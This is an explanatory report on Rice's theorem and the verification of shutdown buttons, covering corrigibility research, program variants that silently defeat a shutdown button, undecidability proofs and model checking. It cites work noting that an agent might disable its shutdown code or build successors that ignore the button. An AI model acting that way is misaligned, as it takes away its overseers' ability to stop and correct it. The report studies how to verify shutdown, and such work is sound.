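# Rice's theorem and the verification of shutdown: which programs can be proved to halt when the button is pressed

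## What does "halts when the button is pressed" mean for a program?

Verifying shutdown means proving from a program's code, before anyone runs it, that the program will halt after someone presses its shutdown button. This is a task for program verification, the part of computer science that proves facts about what programs do. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it will halt in this way. The theorem belongs to computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions algorithms can answer. Verification is still possible in some cases. Some programming languages accept only programs that halt, some checkers may answer "unknown", and a program can come with a proof that a machine can check. How useful these approaches are depends on what "halts when the button is pressed"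 means, and the phrase has at least three reasonable meanings.

### Whose code, and why check it beforehand

A developer may ask this question before running a colleague's script, but increasingly the code is written by an AI system. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that must decide, from the code alone, whether each one may run. This is close to current practice. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) describe current agents that write and run code, browse the web and operate software, mostly without direct human supervision.

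More is at risk when the new program is a successor, meaning a program that an AI system writes to replace, extend or assist itself. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite default incentives to resist. Such a system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and repairs broken safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. In the paper's formal version, the system maximises a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that must give it an incentive to build successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.

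In their example of how this can go wrong, the agent is working on a construction project and writes new software to control all the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines come safely to rest when the button is pressed. But Soares and colleagues examined one design that compensates the agent for being shut down, so that it has no reason to fight the button, and an agent with this design would not sacrifice anything, however small, to make the machines stop safely. Later papers kept the requirement. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, lists it as "corrigible progeny". Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives an incentive to create also have recursively corrigible goals.

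All of these requirements concern a system's aims. A system with exactly the right aims would still have to determine whether each successor's code obeys the button, and so would its human overseer. Checking without limit is not a solution, since Soares and colleagues point out that an agent told to pass on shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might spend significant resources verifying and reverifying it.

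Here, "button" means any signal that the program can test, physical or not; Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, speaks more generally of a shutdown request. The press itself is a given, because halting on command is a different requirement from not trying to prevent or cause the press, as Thornley (2024) makes explicit in *The shutdown problem*.

### The button program and three ways to break it

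A small program will serve as the example throughout.

```
1  repeat forever:
2      if pressed():
3          while any file is open:
4              close one open file
5          halt
6      do_task_step()
```

The function `pressed()` returns true from the press onwards, and `do_task_step()` does one piece of the program's work, which may include opening files. If every task step returns, line 2 detects a press made during a step once that step finishes. Only finitely many files are open at that point, and each pass through lines 3 and 4 leaves one fewer open, so the program reaches line 5.

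Soares and colleagues remark that it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button, and the six-line program is an example. But a very small change can remove its guarantee of halting.

The assumption that every task step returns may fail. For example, a step might search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and return only when it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture says that no such number exists. The conjecture was still open in November 2026, when Pérez-Acle built a similar example on it, and no counterexample was known below 4 × 10¹⁸. If it is true, the program never gets back to line 2 and the button does nothing. The same failure appears in Franco and Gershenson's model of an AI agent, which repeatedly has a computing device run a program and waits for the output. If the program runs forever, the agent hangs.

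The clean-up loop can also fail to end. Suppose a programmer adds a line after line 4 that records each closure in a new log file and leaves that file open. Every pass then closes one file and opens another. Pressing the button still makes the program abandon its task, but the program never reaches line 5.

In the last variant, the task step installs a software update that replaces the button test, `pressed()`, with a function that always returns false. Pressing the button halts the program before the update but has no effect afterwards. Soares and colleagues worry that a capable agent might consider disabling its shutdown code, among other options, but a careless update does the same damage by accident.

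The six lines are identical in the original, the Goldbach variant and the variant with the overwritten test, so a reviewer who read only those lines would pass all three.

For simplicity, the rest of this report assumes that the program ignores any input that arrives after the press. What happens next then depends only on the program's state at the press, so each combination of earlier input and moment of pressing fixes a single run. In real programs, closing a file can mean waiting for a remote server to acknowledge, and a program that waits for a reply that never comes will not halt. The assumption excludes such failures so that the question is only about the code.

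### Three readings of "halts"

What counts as shutting down is less obvious than it looks. Soares and colleagues raise the case of an agent that is halfway through constructing a building when the signal comes. Dropping control of the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the half-finished structure could keep parts of the agent active for hours or days. Three precise readings cover most of what people want:

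- **Eventual shutdown:** for every input and every moment of pressing, the program halts at some later time.
- **Shutdown within a deadline:** for every input and every moment of pressing, the program halts within a fixed number *k* of steps.
- **No outside action after the press:** once someone presses the button, the program sends nothing further to the outside world, whether or not it halts.

A deadline implies eventual shutdown, but the converse is false, as the button program shows. Suppose each task step takes at most 1,000 machine steps, each pass of the closing loop takes 20, and the button test and the halt together take 10. If the program never has more than 100 files open, it halts within 1,000 + 100 × 20 + 10 = 3,010 steps of any press. If there is no cap and every task step opens another file, the program still halts after every press, but no deadline of *k* steps holds for all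 presses, because more than *k* files will be open if the press comes late enough.

People who write specifications often miss this gap. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, note that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some bound I haven't worked out", and they give a tiny system for which that reading is wrong. A signal is on in the starting state, where the system may linger as long as it likes; it may then pass through a state where the signal is off, into a final state where the signal stays on for good. Every run eventually has the signal on permanently, yet for each *k* some run lingers for *k* steps before its one flicker. (Their example needs the word "permanently". If a system with finitely many states always reaches some particular kind of state, such as a halted one, it does so within as many steps as it has states. So the button program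 needs its unlimited supply of files to open the gap.)

Whether a program takes outside action after the press is separate from whether, or how soon, it halts. A variant that emails a short report before line 5 can meet a tight deadline and still act on the world after the press. The variant with the endless log files runs forever but takes no outside action, if writing to its own disk does not count. The table assumes that it does not count, and that task steps send no messages except where stated.

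| Program | Eventual shutdown | Within a deadline | No outside action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button program, short task steps, at most 100 files | yes | yes | yes |
| Same, no limit on files | yes | no | yes |
| Same as the top row, but emails a report before halting | yes | yes | no |
| Clean-up loop that keeps opening log files | no | no | yes |
| Goldbach search as the task step, if the conjecture is true | no | no | yes |
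| Overwritten button test, task steps that post to a website | no | no | no |

The proviso about silent task steps matters because a program with no bugs can still act after the press. If a step ends by sending an email and the button is pressed halfway through the step, the email still goes out. Testing the button again just before each email leaves less time for this to happen, but a press can still fall between the test and the sending unless the machine performs both as one indivisible action.

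### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists sort such requirements by whether a finite part of a run can reveal a violation. Lamport explains in *Liveness* that if a run violates a safety property, some finite part of the run is enough to show it. To detect a violation of a liveness property, one would have to see the entire run, which may be infinite.

The exact definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states σ, repeating the last state forever if the program halts, and a property P as a set of such sequences. A program has the property when all its runs belong to P. Write σᵢ for the first *i* states of σ. Then P is a safety property if

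$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

that is, if every bad run contains a point after which no continuation β can repair it. P is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P,$$

that is, if every finite beginning α has some continuation that satisfies P.

The requirement that a program take no outside action after the press is a safety property. A single message sent after the press violates it, and nothing the program does later can undo the violation. Eventual shutdown is a liveness property, of the type Alpern and Schneider call "leads-to", because it requires that any press lead to a halt. No finite stretch of running after the press violates this property, since the program might still halt on the next step.

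Shutdown within a deadline is stricter than eventual shutdown, and it is a safety property because anyone who counts *k* steps after the press and finds the program still running has seen a violation. Watching for a finite number of steps can't reveal a violation of eventual shutdown, since the program could still halt later. Even a very long deadline gives a safety property, and Lamport's example is that something happens in less than a billion years. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) attributes the difference to the fact that time keeps moving, which gives "soon" many of the characteristics of safety.

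Lamport gives two reasons to study eventual shutdown, even though a halt in a billion years is no use to the person at the button. First, a program that never halts cannot meet any deadline. Second, understanding why a program eventually halts often helps in working out how quickly it does. For example, the argument that the button program halts counts open files, and the same count gives the 3,010 steps.

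Safety and liveness properties also call for different proofs, according to Alpern and Schneider. One proves safety by finding an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true at every step, and liveness by finding a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of open files. Many practical requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "halt eventually, and send nothing in the meantime." Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

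### Deciding, confirming and checking

So far we have considered what we can learn from a single run. Someone who has only the code has to reason about every possible run, one for each combination of input and moment of pressing, which is a problem for computability theory.

Its results concern Turing-complete languages, which can express any computation that a computer could carry out given unlimited time and memory. Python is Turing-complete if we ignore the machine's limits, but a language is not if its only loops repeat a number of times fixed before the loop starts. The best-known question about Turing-complete languages is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program halts on a given input. No algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability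 of the halting problem?*, found that the word "halt" does not occur there and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

A set of programs is decidable if some algorithm always halts and correctly determines whether a given program is in the set. The programs that halt on input 0 within 1,000 steps form a decidable set, because one can run any program for 1,000 steps and check whether it has halted. A set is confirmable (textbooks say "computably enumerable") if some procedure eventually returns yes for every member and never for a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. The programs that halt on input 0, with no time limit, form a confirmable set, because one can run any program and return yes if it halts. If both a set and its complement are confirmable, the set is decidable,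 because one can run the two procedures side by side until one of them returns yes.

Pérez-Acle proves that this asymmetry carries over to rules of conduct. For the rule "never perform the forbidden action", a procedure can confirm every violation, but none can confirm every case of compliance. For "always answer eventually, whatever the input", no procedure can do either. Requiring a program to take no outside action after the button is pressed resembles the first rule, while requiring it to shut down eventually resembles the second and is therefore harder to certify.

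All three readings are semantic properties, which means they depend on what a program does, not on how it is written. Adding an instruction that the program can never reach changes its text but not its behaviour, so, as Franco and Gershenson observe, every program has infinitely many equivalents that are written differently. A check that works by matching text can therefore give different answers for programs that behave identically.

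A check is sound if it never approves a program that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every program that has it. For eventual shutdown, a check that approves only exact copies of the button program with a task step that an expert has already proved harmless is sound but of little use. A check that approves every program is complete. A check that looks only for lines 1 to 6 is neither sound nor complete, because it approves the variant with the overwritten test and rejects a correct program whose loop is written differently.

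A sound and complete check that always gave an answer would decide whether a program eventually shuts down after the button is pressed. No such check exists for programs in a Turing-complete language, so every check accepts some programs that don't shut down, rejects some that do, or gives no answer for some programs.

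## Why can no algorithm decide it for every program?

If an algorithm were right about every button program, we could use it to decide whether any given program halts. No algorithm can do that for every program, so none is right about every button program. The argument requires a proof that the halting problem is undecidable and a way to build any halting question into a button program.

### The halting problem

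Suppose D is an algorithm that takes the text of a program p and an input x, always stops, and correctly returns "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it does not. A program's text is a finite string, so it can also serve as an input. We can then write a program G that takes a text p and runs D to find out whether p halts when given its own text. G loops forever if D returns "yes" and halts if D returns "no". When G runs on its own text, D's answer is about that same run, and G does the opposite of what D predicts. This contradicts the assumption that D is always correct, so no such algorithm exists.

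Running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it halts. No algorithm can confirm non-halting for every program that runs forever, because running such an algorithm alongside the program itself would decide the halting problem, which is undecidable. This is the main limit on shutdown checks.

### Rice's theorem

Rice proved a much more general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University and published it in 1953. It concerns the function that a program computes. On each input a program either halts with some output or runs forever, so it computes a partial function, which may have no value on some inputs. φₚ denotes the partial function that program p computes. Two programs compute the same function if, on every input, either both halt with the same output or both run forever.

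A property P of programs is semantic, in the sense the theorem needs, if it depends only on this function:

$$\varphi_p = \varphi_q \;\Rightarrow\; \bigl(P(p) \Leftrightarrow P(q)\bigr).$$

A semantic property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. By Rice's theorem, no non-trivial semantic property is decidable. "Halts on every input" and "returns the square of its input" are both non-trivial and semantic, so no algorithm can decide either one for every program. "Has fewer than 100 lines" is not semantic, and an algorithm can decide it by counting the lines.

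For the proof, suppose an algorithm D decides a non-trivial semantic property P. Consider a program that loops forever on every input, and assume that it lacks P. (If it has P, use the property "lacks P" instead, which D also decides if we swap its answers.) Some program g has P, because P is non-trivial. Let M be any program with its input already filled in, so that M either halts or runs forever. Now write a program T that does the following on an input y:

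1. Run M and throw away the result.
2. Run g on y and return whatever g returns.

If M halts, T computes the same function as g, so T has P. If M runs forever, T never reaches step 2 on any input, so it computes the same function as the looping program and lacks P. Running D on T would therefore decide whether M halts, which no algorithm can do for every M.

For example, if P is "returns the square of its input", T runs M and then returns y × y. We can write the text of T by pasting M in front of g, and D works from that text, so the argument doesn't require anyone to run T.

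*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the difficulty is confined to self-referential programs like G. The proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can do this for every equation. Given one program that has P and another that lacks it, we can write, for any equation, two new programs that both search for a solution. On finding one, the first new program behaves like the program that has P and the second like the program that lacks it. If the equation has a solution, a decider for P must therefore give the two new programs different answers. If it has none, both search forever, so they compute the same function and must get the same answer. Comparing the two answers would therefore show whether the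 equation has a solution.

Brossard checked this proof in the Rocq proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. He also wrote the search as a short C program. Given x₁² − x₂² − x₃² − 1, it finds the solution (1, 0, 0) and halts. Given x₁² + 1, it runs forever. The programs on which the decider fails are simple searches that any programmer could write. The argument still depends on self-reference indirectly, because the machine-checked proof that Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable relies on the halting problem.

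### A common mistake about deadlines

Rice's theorem applies to eventual shutdown with one extra step, because a button program reacts to an event as well as computing a function. For any ordinary program q that reads a whole number, we can build a button program that counts its rounds and, when it detects a press in round n, runs q on n and then halts. This button program halts after every press exactly when q halts on every n. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every q whether q halts on every n, so no algorithm can decide eventual shutdown for every button program.

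A property such as "halts within 1,000 steps on empty input" is decidable, as noted earlier. It is also non-trivial, since a program that halts at once has it and one that first counts to a million does not. People often go wrong about deadlines because they remember Rice's theorem as "every interesting question about what a program does is undecidable".

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the property is not semantic in Rice's sense. A program that returns 0 immediately and a program that counts to a million and then returns 0 compute the same function, but only the first halts within 1,000 steps. Running time and any emails a program sends before it returns its output are part of its behavior, but not part of the function φₚ that it computes. So Rice's theorem doesn't prove that shutdown within a deadline or "no outside action after the press" is undecidable, although both are.

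Setting a deadline for shutdown does not make the question decidable. An algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, halts within 1,000 steps on every input. The machine reads at most one symbol of its input per step, so only the first 1,000 symbols can matter, and there are finitely many ways to fill them in. But a shutdown deadline starts at the press, which may come after any number of steps. The 1,000 steps can therefore begin in infinitely many different situations, and a program can meet the deadline in the first trillion of them and miss it in the next.

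### Three button programs that hide a halting question

We can prove directly that shutdown is undecidable by building button programs around M, which, as before, is any program with its input filled in. We assume that task steps are short, send nothing and open no files, so that any problem comes from M.

Program A runs M after the press and then halts.

```
A:  repeat forever:
        if pressed():
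            run M
            halt
        do_task_step()
```

A halts after every press if M halts, and after none if M runs forever. A therefore has eventual shutdown exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that decided eventual shutdown would decide the halting problem. Violations of eventual shutdown are not confirmable either, because a procedure that could confirm every violation would confirm that M runs forever whenever it does, and no procedure can do that for every M. A has the same structure as an ordinary program that finishes saving its work before it halts, with M in place of the saving.

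Program B counts its rounds and, after the press, looks back at what M would have done in that many steps.

```
B:  n = 0
    repeat forever:
        if pressed():
            simulate M for n steps
            if M has halted: loop forever
            halt
        do_task_step()
        n = n + 1
```

If M never halts, the simulation always ends with M still running, and B halts after every press. If M halts at step s, B halts after any press it detects while n is below s, but loops forever after any later press. So B has eventual shutdown exactly when M never halts, and confirming that B complies would confirm that M never halts. Compliance with eventual shutdown is therefore not confirmable either. Testing gives little protection, because if s is a million, a tester could press the button in each of the first million rounds, using a separate run for each, and see B halt every time.

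B's simulation takes longer the later the press comes, so B does not help with deadlines. Program C simulates M before the press, one step per round.

```
C:  repeat forever:
        if M has not halted:
            if pressed():
                halt
            advance M by one step
        do_task_step()
```

Suppose a task step takes at most 1,000 machine steps, the button test and the halt together take 10, and advancing M and checking whether it has halted takes 50. If M never halts, C tests the button in every round and halts within 1,060 steps of any press. If M halts, C stops testing the button, and later presses have no effect. C therefore meets a deadline of 1,060 steps exactly when M never halts, and no procedure can confirm this for every M that never halts. The variant whose software update overwrites the button test fails in the same way, except that here M determines whether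 the failure ever happens.

C could also be used in place of B, since a program that no longer tests the button never shuts down. But B tests the button in every round and goes wrong only after the test, whereas C halts as soon as it detects a press and goes wrong before detecting one. Requiring a button test in every round therefore doesn't exclude B, and requiring an immediate halt after a detected press doesn't exclude C.

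A small change to A is enough for the requirement "no outside action after the press". On a press, the program runs M silently and then sends an email, so it complies exactly when M never halts. Pérez-Acle uses the same construction, taken from earlier work by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, for a program that solves a puzzle and then opens a safe. That program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

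### Which answers a procedure can confirm

Even if the question is undecidable, one of the two answers, "complies" or "violates", may still be confirmable. For a deadline of *k* steps, a procedure can confirm violations. Each trial tests one input and one moment of pressing and ends *k* steps after the press, so the procedure can try all combinations one after another and will eventually reach any that breaks the deadline. It can also confirm outside actions after the press this way, provided that it tries longer and longer runs.

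To compare the three readings exactly, let H(x, n, t) mean that on input x, with the press at moment n, the program has halted by t steps after the press. A computer can check any single case of H by running the program. The two readings that concern halting are then

$$\text{deadline } k:\;\; \forall x\,\forall n\; H(x,n,k) \qquad\qquad \text{eventual shutdown}:\;\; \forall x\,\forall n\,\exists t\; H(x,n,t).$$

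Logicians sort such statements into the arithmetical hierarchy by the order of "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃) in front of the part a computer can check. A statement that needs only "for every" is at level Π₁, and one that needs "for every" followed by "there is" is at level Π₂. A single bad pair of x and n refutes the deadline statement. Refuting eventual shutdown requires a pair for which no t works, and no finite run can show that.

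| Reading | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual shutdown | no | no | Π₂ |
| Shutdown within *k* steps | yes | no | Π₁ |
| No outside action after the press | yes | no | Π₁ |

Pérez-Acle proved this asymmetry for rules of conduct. His rule that a program must eventually answer every question becomes eventual shutdown if presses in different rounds replace the questions, and his proof that compliance is not confirmable uses the same trick as program B. He also showed that the levels are exact. Every Π₂ question translates into one about whether a particular program always answers, and every Π₁ question into one about whether a particular program never performs the forbidden action, so restating the rules cannot lower their level.

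An imaginary oracle that correctly answers every halting question about ordinary programs illustrates the gap between the levels. To decide whether a program meets its deadline, we could write a procedure that searches for a violation and ask the oracle whether that procedure halts. If it doesn't, the program complies. For eventual shutdown, we could search for a press after which, according to the oracle, the program never halts. The program complies if this search never ends, but we can't ask the oracle whether it ends, because a search that consults the oracle is not an ordinary program. Pérez-Acle proves that deciding his "always answer" rule takes a second, stronger oracle, one for the halting problem of machines that consult the first.

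The Collatz conjecture has the Π₂ form in a way that is easy to turn into a button program. Start from a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. The conjecture is that the sequence always reaches 1. Now let a program respond to a press in round n by following this rule from n until it reaches 1, and then halting. It shuts down after every press exactly when the conjecture is true. If some sequence went round in a circle that avoids 1, a procedure could notice the repetition and confirm the violation. If some sequence grew forever, watching it would settle nothing. (Pérez-Acle mentions Collatz alongside Goldbach as if both were Π₁ statements, but in its usual form only Goldbach's conjecture is.)

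The gain from a deadline depends on putting the number into the requirement. "There is some fixed number of steps within which the program always halts" looks like a harmless relaxation, but it puts a new "there is" at the front of the statement:

$$\exists k\,\forall x\,\forall n\; H(x,n,k).$$

Program A satisfies this exactly when M halts, and program C satisfies it exactly when M never halts. So, as with eventual shutdown, no algorithm can confirm every case of compliance, and none can confirm every case of violation. For violations to be discoverable, the requirement has to state a specific time limit.

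### What finite evidence can settle

The Rice–Shapiro theorem, named after Rice and Norman Shapiro, explains the pattern in the table in general terms. It applies to properties that are semantic in Rice's sense, which can be treated as properties of functions. One function is a finite part of another if it has values on only finitely many inputs and the other function agrees with it on all of them. By the theorem, if a semantic property is confirmable, a function has it exactly when some finite part of the function has it.

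A confirming procedure must stop at some point, and by then it can have checked only finitely many outputs. Two constructions show that reading the code does not get around this limit.

Suppose first that a confirmable property holds for a function f but for no finite part of f. We can write a program that, on input n, simulates M for n steps, loops forever if M has halted, and otherwise computes f(n). If M never halts, the program computes f and has the property. If M halts, the program computes only a finite part of f, so it lacks the property. A procedure that confirms the property would therefore also confirm that M never halts, and no procedure can do that for every M. This program is B with "compute f(n)" in place of "halt".

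Now suppose a confirmable property holds for some finite part of a function g but not for g itself. We can build a program that runs M alongside a program for the finite part, returns the finite part's value if that comes first, and switches to computing g if M halts. This program computes g if M halts and only the finite part if M never halts, so confirming the property would again confirm that M never halts.

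For eventual shutdown, neither compliance nor violation is confirmable. The button program that runs q after the press complies exactly when q's function has a value on every input. Compliance is not confirmable because no finite part of a function has that property. Violation is not confirmable either, because the function with no values counts as a violation, yet it is a finite part of every function, including those that have values everywhere.

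The Rice–Shapiro theorem, like Rice's, deals only with outputs. Pérez-Acle proves a counterpart for everything an observer can see a program do, including messages it sends along the way. For a rule about visible behaviour, he shows that compliance is confirmable exactly when some procedure can list finite records of behaviour such that the compliant programs are those whose behaviour begins with, or matches, one of the records. The same holds for violation. A silent program that runs forever has no visible behaviour, so every program's behaviour begins with what the silent one does. It follows that if a rule permits some programs and forbids others, compliance is not confirmable when the silent program complies, and violation is not confirmable when it doesn't. The silent program obeys "no outside action after the press", so compliance with that rule is not confirmable. Violations of eventual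 shutdown are not confirmable either (if halting counts as visible), because the silent program never halts.

The third rule in Pérez-Acle's asymmetry theorem is that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. Here too, neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed. Compliance can't be confirmed because a program that publishes nothing complies. Violation can't be confirmed because a program that publishes 1 for one value of the secret and nothing for the other leaks the secret, but no finite record of its runs rules out that the second run is merely slow and will also publish 1, which would make the program compliant.

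The observer in this theorem has no clock, so the theorem does not cover deadlines, and the argument for them remains program C. Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require, where possible, something that the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A finite record can show that the program has met such a requirement, and nothing the program does later can change that. "Halts if someone presses the button in the first round, on empty input" is also a requirement of this kind, and a single successful test establishes it, but it is much weaker than halting after every press.

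### A shutdown that depends on Goldbach's conjecture

All these results are about algorithms that must handle every program. For any single button program, a correct algorithm exists, because either the algorithm that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. Knowing which one is correct can be as hard as solving an open problem in mathematics.

In program C, let M be the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. C advances the search by one machine step per round and keeps testing the button unless the search succeeds, so it meets its deadline of 1,060 steps if and only if the conjecture is true. A proof of the conjecture would therefore show that C meets its deadline, but it would also show that the button is useless in the original button program when the same search is one of its task steps.

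Testing will not show which it is. Pérez-Acle ran a Goldbach search that opens a safe if it finds a counterexample, with limits from 10 steps to a million. It passed every time, and the longest run covered the even numbers up to 2,000,004. As a control, he used a program that looks for a counterexample to the false claim that every square is below one million, and the test detected the violation at step 1,001. Testing can find a violation that occurs early enough, but any counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would take far more than a million steps to reach.

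Mathematicians and AI systems can still settle individual cases. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news article, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker form of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two positive whole numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. These numbers include all the primes, but also numbers such as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. Alexander Mangerel had proved this in 2024 only for sufficiently large even numbers, and only by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The new proof needs neither restriction, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. If M searches for a counterexample to this weaker statement, C now provably meets its deadline. The result does not settle the case where M searches for a counterexample to the original conjecture.

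The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes, is a similar example. Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is equivalent to an inequality about the divisors of whole numbers, which a program can test for 1, 2, 3 and so on. If M searches for a number that breaks the inequality, C keeps testing its button forever exactly when the hypothesis is true. Nobody knew whether it was true until November 2026. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* recounts that mathematicians then had a proof, found with AI. It follows that this version of C meets its deadline after every press.

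## Do finite memory and time limits make it decidable in practice?

The proofs in the last section all depend on unlimited memory. Program C, for example, simulates M for as long as M runs, and M may need any amount of space. Real computers have finite memory, which makes shutdown decidable. A machine with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* states, so an algorithm can in principle examine them all. In practice there may be too many to examine, and a time limit on the program does not solve this problem in the worst case.

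### Looking for a cycle

A state is everything inside the machine that affects what it does next, which is the contents of its memory and its position in the program. Before the press, the next state also depends on the input. After the press, the program ignores input, so each state has exactly one successor. The run then either halts or returns to an earlier state and repeats the same cycle forever.

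An algorithm can decide eventual shutdown by trying every possible input to list the states the program can reach before a press, then following the path that a press starts from each state. The program has eventual shutdown exactly when none of these paths enters a cycle. The length of the longest path is the tightest deadline the program meets, and the program breaks the rule against outside action if it sends a message anywhere on a path. Eventual shutdown is no longer at a higher level than the other two readings, because a repeated state is finite evidence that a program will never halt.

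A version of the button program with three bits of memory has eight states. One bit records whether someone has pressed the button, and the other two count the open files, from 0 to 3. The states are W0, W1, W2 and W3 while the program is working, and C3, C2, C1 and H after a press. The digit is the number of open files. In H, no files are open and the program has halted. A task step can open or close one file. A press takes the program from W3 to C3, W2 to C2, W1 to C1, and W0 straight to H.

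In the original version, each clean-up step closes one file. In a faulty version, closing a file while exactly two are open also opens two log files, so the number of open files rises from 2 to 3.

| State at the press | Original clean-up | Faulty clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| W0 | H | H |
| W1 | C1, H | C1, H |
| W2 | C2, C1, H | C2, C3, C2, C3, … |
| W3 | C3, C2, C1, H | C3, C2, C3, C2, … |

The original has no cycle and always halts within three steps of reacting to the press. The faulty version never halts if the press comes in W2 or W3. But if its task steps never have more than one file open, it can't reach W2 or W3, so it also halts after every press. The search therefore has to cover the task steps as well as the clean-up loop.

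Pérez-Acle did this kind of exact classification for all 2,744 deterministic three-state models. Of these, 392 comply with the rule that a program must always answer eventually, and they are exactly the ones whose state graph has no cycle.

### State explosion

Three bits are easy. Forty bits, enough to store five characters of text, give 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 × 10¹². A checker that examined a billion states per second would need 18 minutes, and about 137 gigabytes just to mark which ones it had visited. Every ten extra bits multiply the time by 1,024, so 50 bits take 13 days and 60 bits take 36 years. Tripakis (2019), in *State explosion*, puts the number of states of the innermost cache of a single processor core at about 2 to the power 512,000. (A neural network of fixed size is finite too, and usually much larger than that cache.)

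This growth is called state explosion, and model checking is the field that tries to contain it. A model checker takes a finite-state system and a requirement written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Eventual shutdown is

$$\mathrm{AG}\,(\text{pressed} \Rightarrow \mathrm{AF}\;\text{halted}),$$

where AG means "in every reachable state" and AF means "on every continuation, at some point". The basic algorithm works backwards. It starts with the halted states, adds every state whose successors are all in the set already, and repeats until nothing changes. In the original eight-state program the set grows from H to C1, then C2, then C3. In the faulty one it stops at C1, because C2 leads to C3 and C3 leads to C2, so neither can enter the set first.

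The running time is proportional to the number of states. In their 2009 *Turing Lecture*, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, three founders of the field, suggest that listing states one by one may be enough for systems with about a million states. They add that no method can avoid state explosion in the worst case, assuming that P differs from PSPACE, which means roughly that some problems solvable with modest memory need far more than modest time.

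Most useful systems are easier to check than the worst case. In 1987 Ken McMillan realised that a checker could store a set of states as a compact Boolean formula. A formula for "the button is pressed and at least one file is open" may describe billions of states, and the checker can compute the successors of all of them together. This made it possible to check systems with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements raised that to 10¹²⁰. The method works when the system has regularities that keep the formula small. The type of formula McMillan used always grows exponentially with *n* when it represents the middle bit of the product of two *n*-bit numbers.

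Another method is to leave out information and restore it only where necessary. Suppose the checker records only whether any file is open. Closing a file may leave others open, so in this simplified system "some open" can follow itself forever, and the checker finds a cycle. It cannot reproduce the cycle in the real program, because the number of open files falls at each step, so it splits "some open" into finer states and tries again. If the simplified system has no cycle, the real program has none either, because every step of the real program is also possible in the simplified system.

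When several processes run side by side, much of the state explosion comes from the many possible orders of events. If two processes each close their own file, the result is the same whichever goes first, so the checker can skip one of the two orders.

A fourth method looks for violations of a fixed length. In a finite system, a failure to shut down is a path that passes through a button press and then enters a cycle without halting. The checker writes "there is such a path of length *k*" as a Boolean formula and passes it to a SAT solver, which searches for values that make the formula true. Emerson and colleagues describe a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells, and so up to 2⁹⁵¹⁰ states. The method found its shortest bug, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. Finding no violation of length *k* proves little, because a longer one may exist, and a length at which the search can safely stop is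 usually hard to compute. *Model checking* (2019) also lists IC3, a method that can prove a system safe without unrolling long paths, by building an invariant piece by piece.

The results on hardware are good. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports how tools performed with one hour and 120 gigabytes of memory per problem. On liveness properties, which include eventual shutdown, nuXmv solved 220 of 264 problems, finding 107 violations and 113 proofs. On safety properties of circuits, rIC3 solved 274 of 330 problems, after the organisers had removed the easy cases. Of the 594 problems in these two tracks, 86 were not solved by any tool. The tools also make mistakes. Separate checkers rejected 23 of the 833 violations they reported and 9 of the 992 proofs.

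Software is harder to check than circuits. Emerson and colleagues point out that an exact finite model of a circuit follows almost directly from its design, whereas for a program in C or Java someone must first define precisely what the language means and then simplify the program enough to search it. A six-line button program on a laptop shares the machine with an operating system and gigabytes of data. A checker can handle it only by leaving out nearly all of that, so the guarantee depends on having left out nothing that affects the result.

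### Infinite systems that remain decidable

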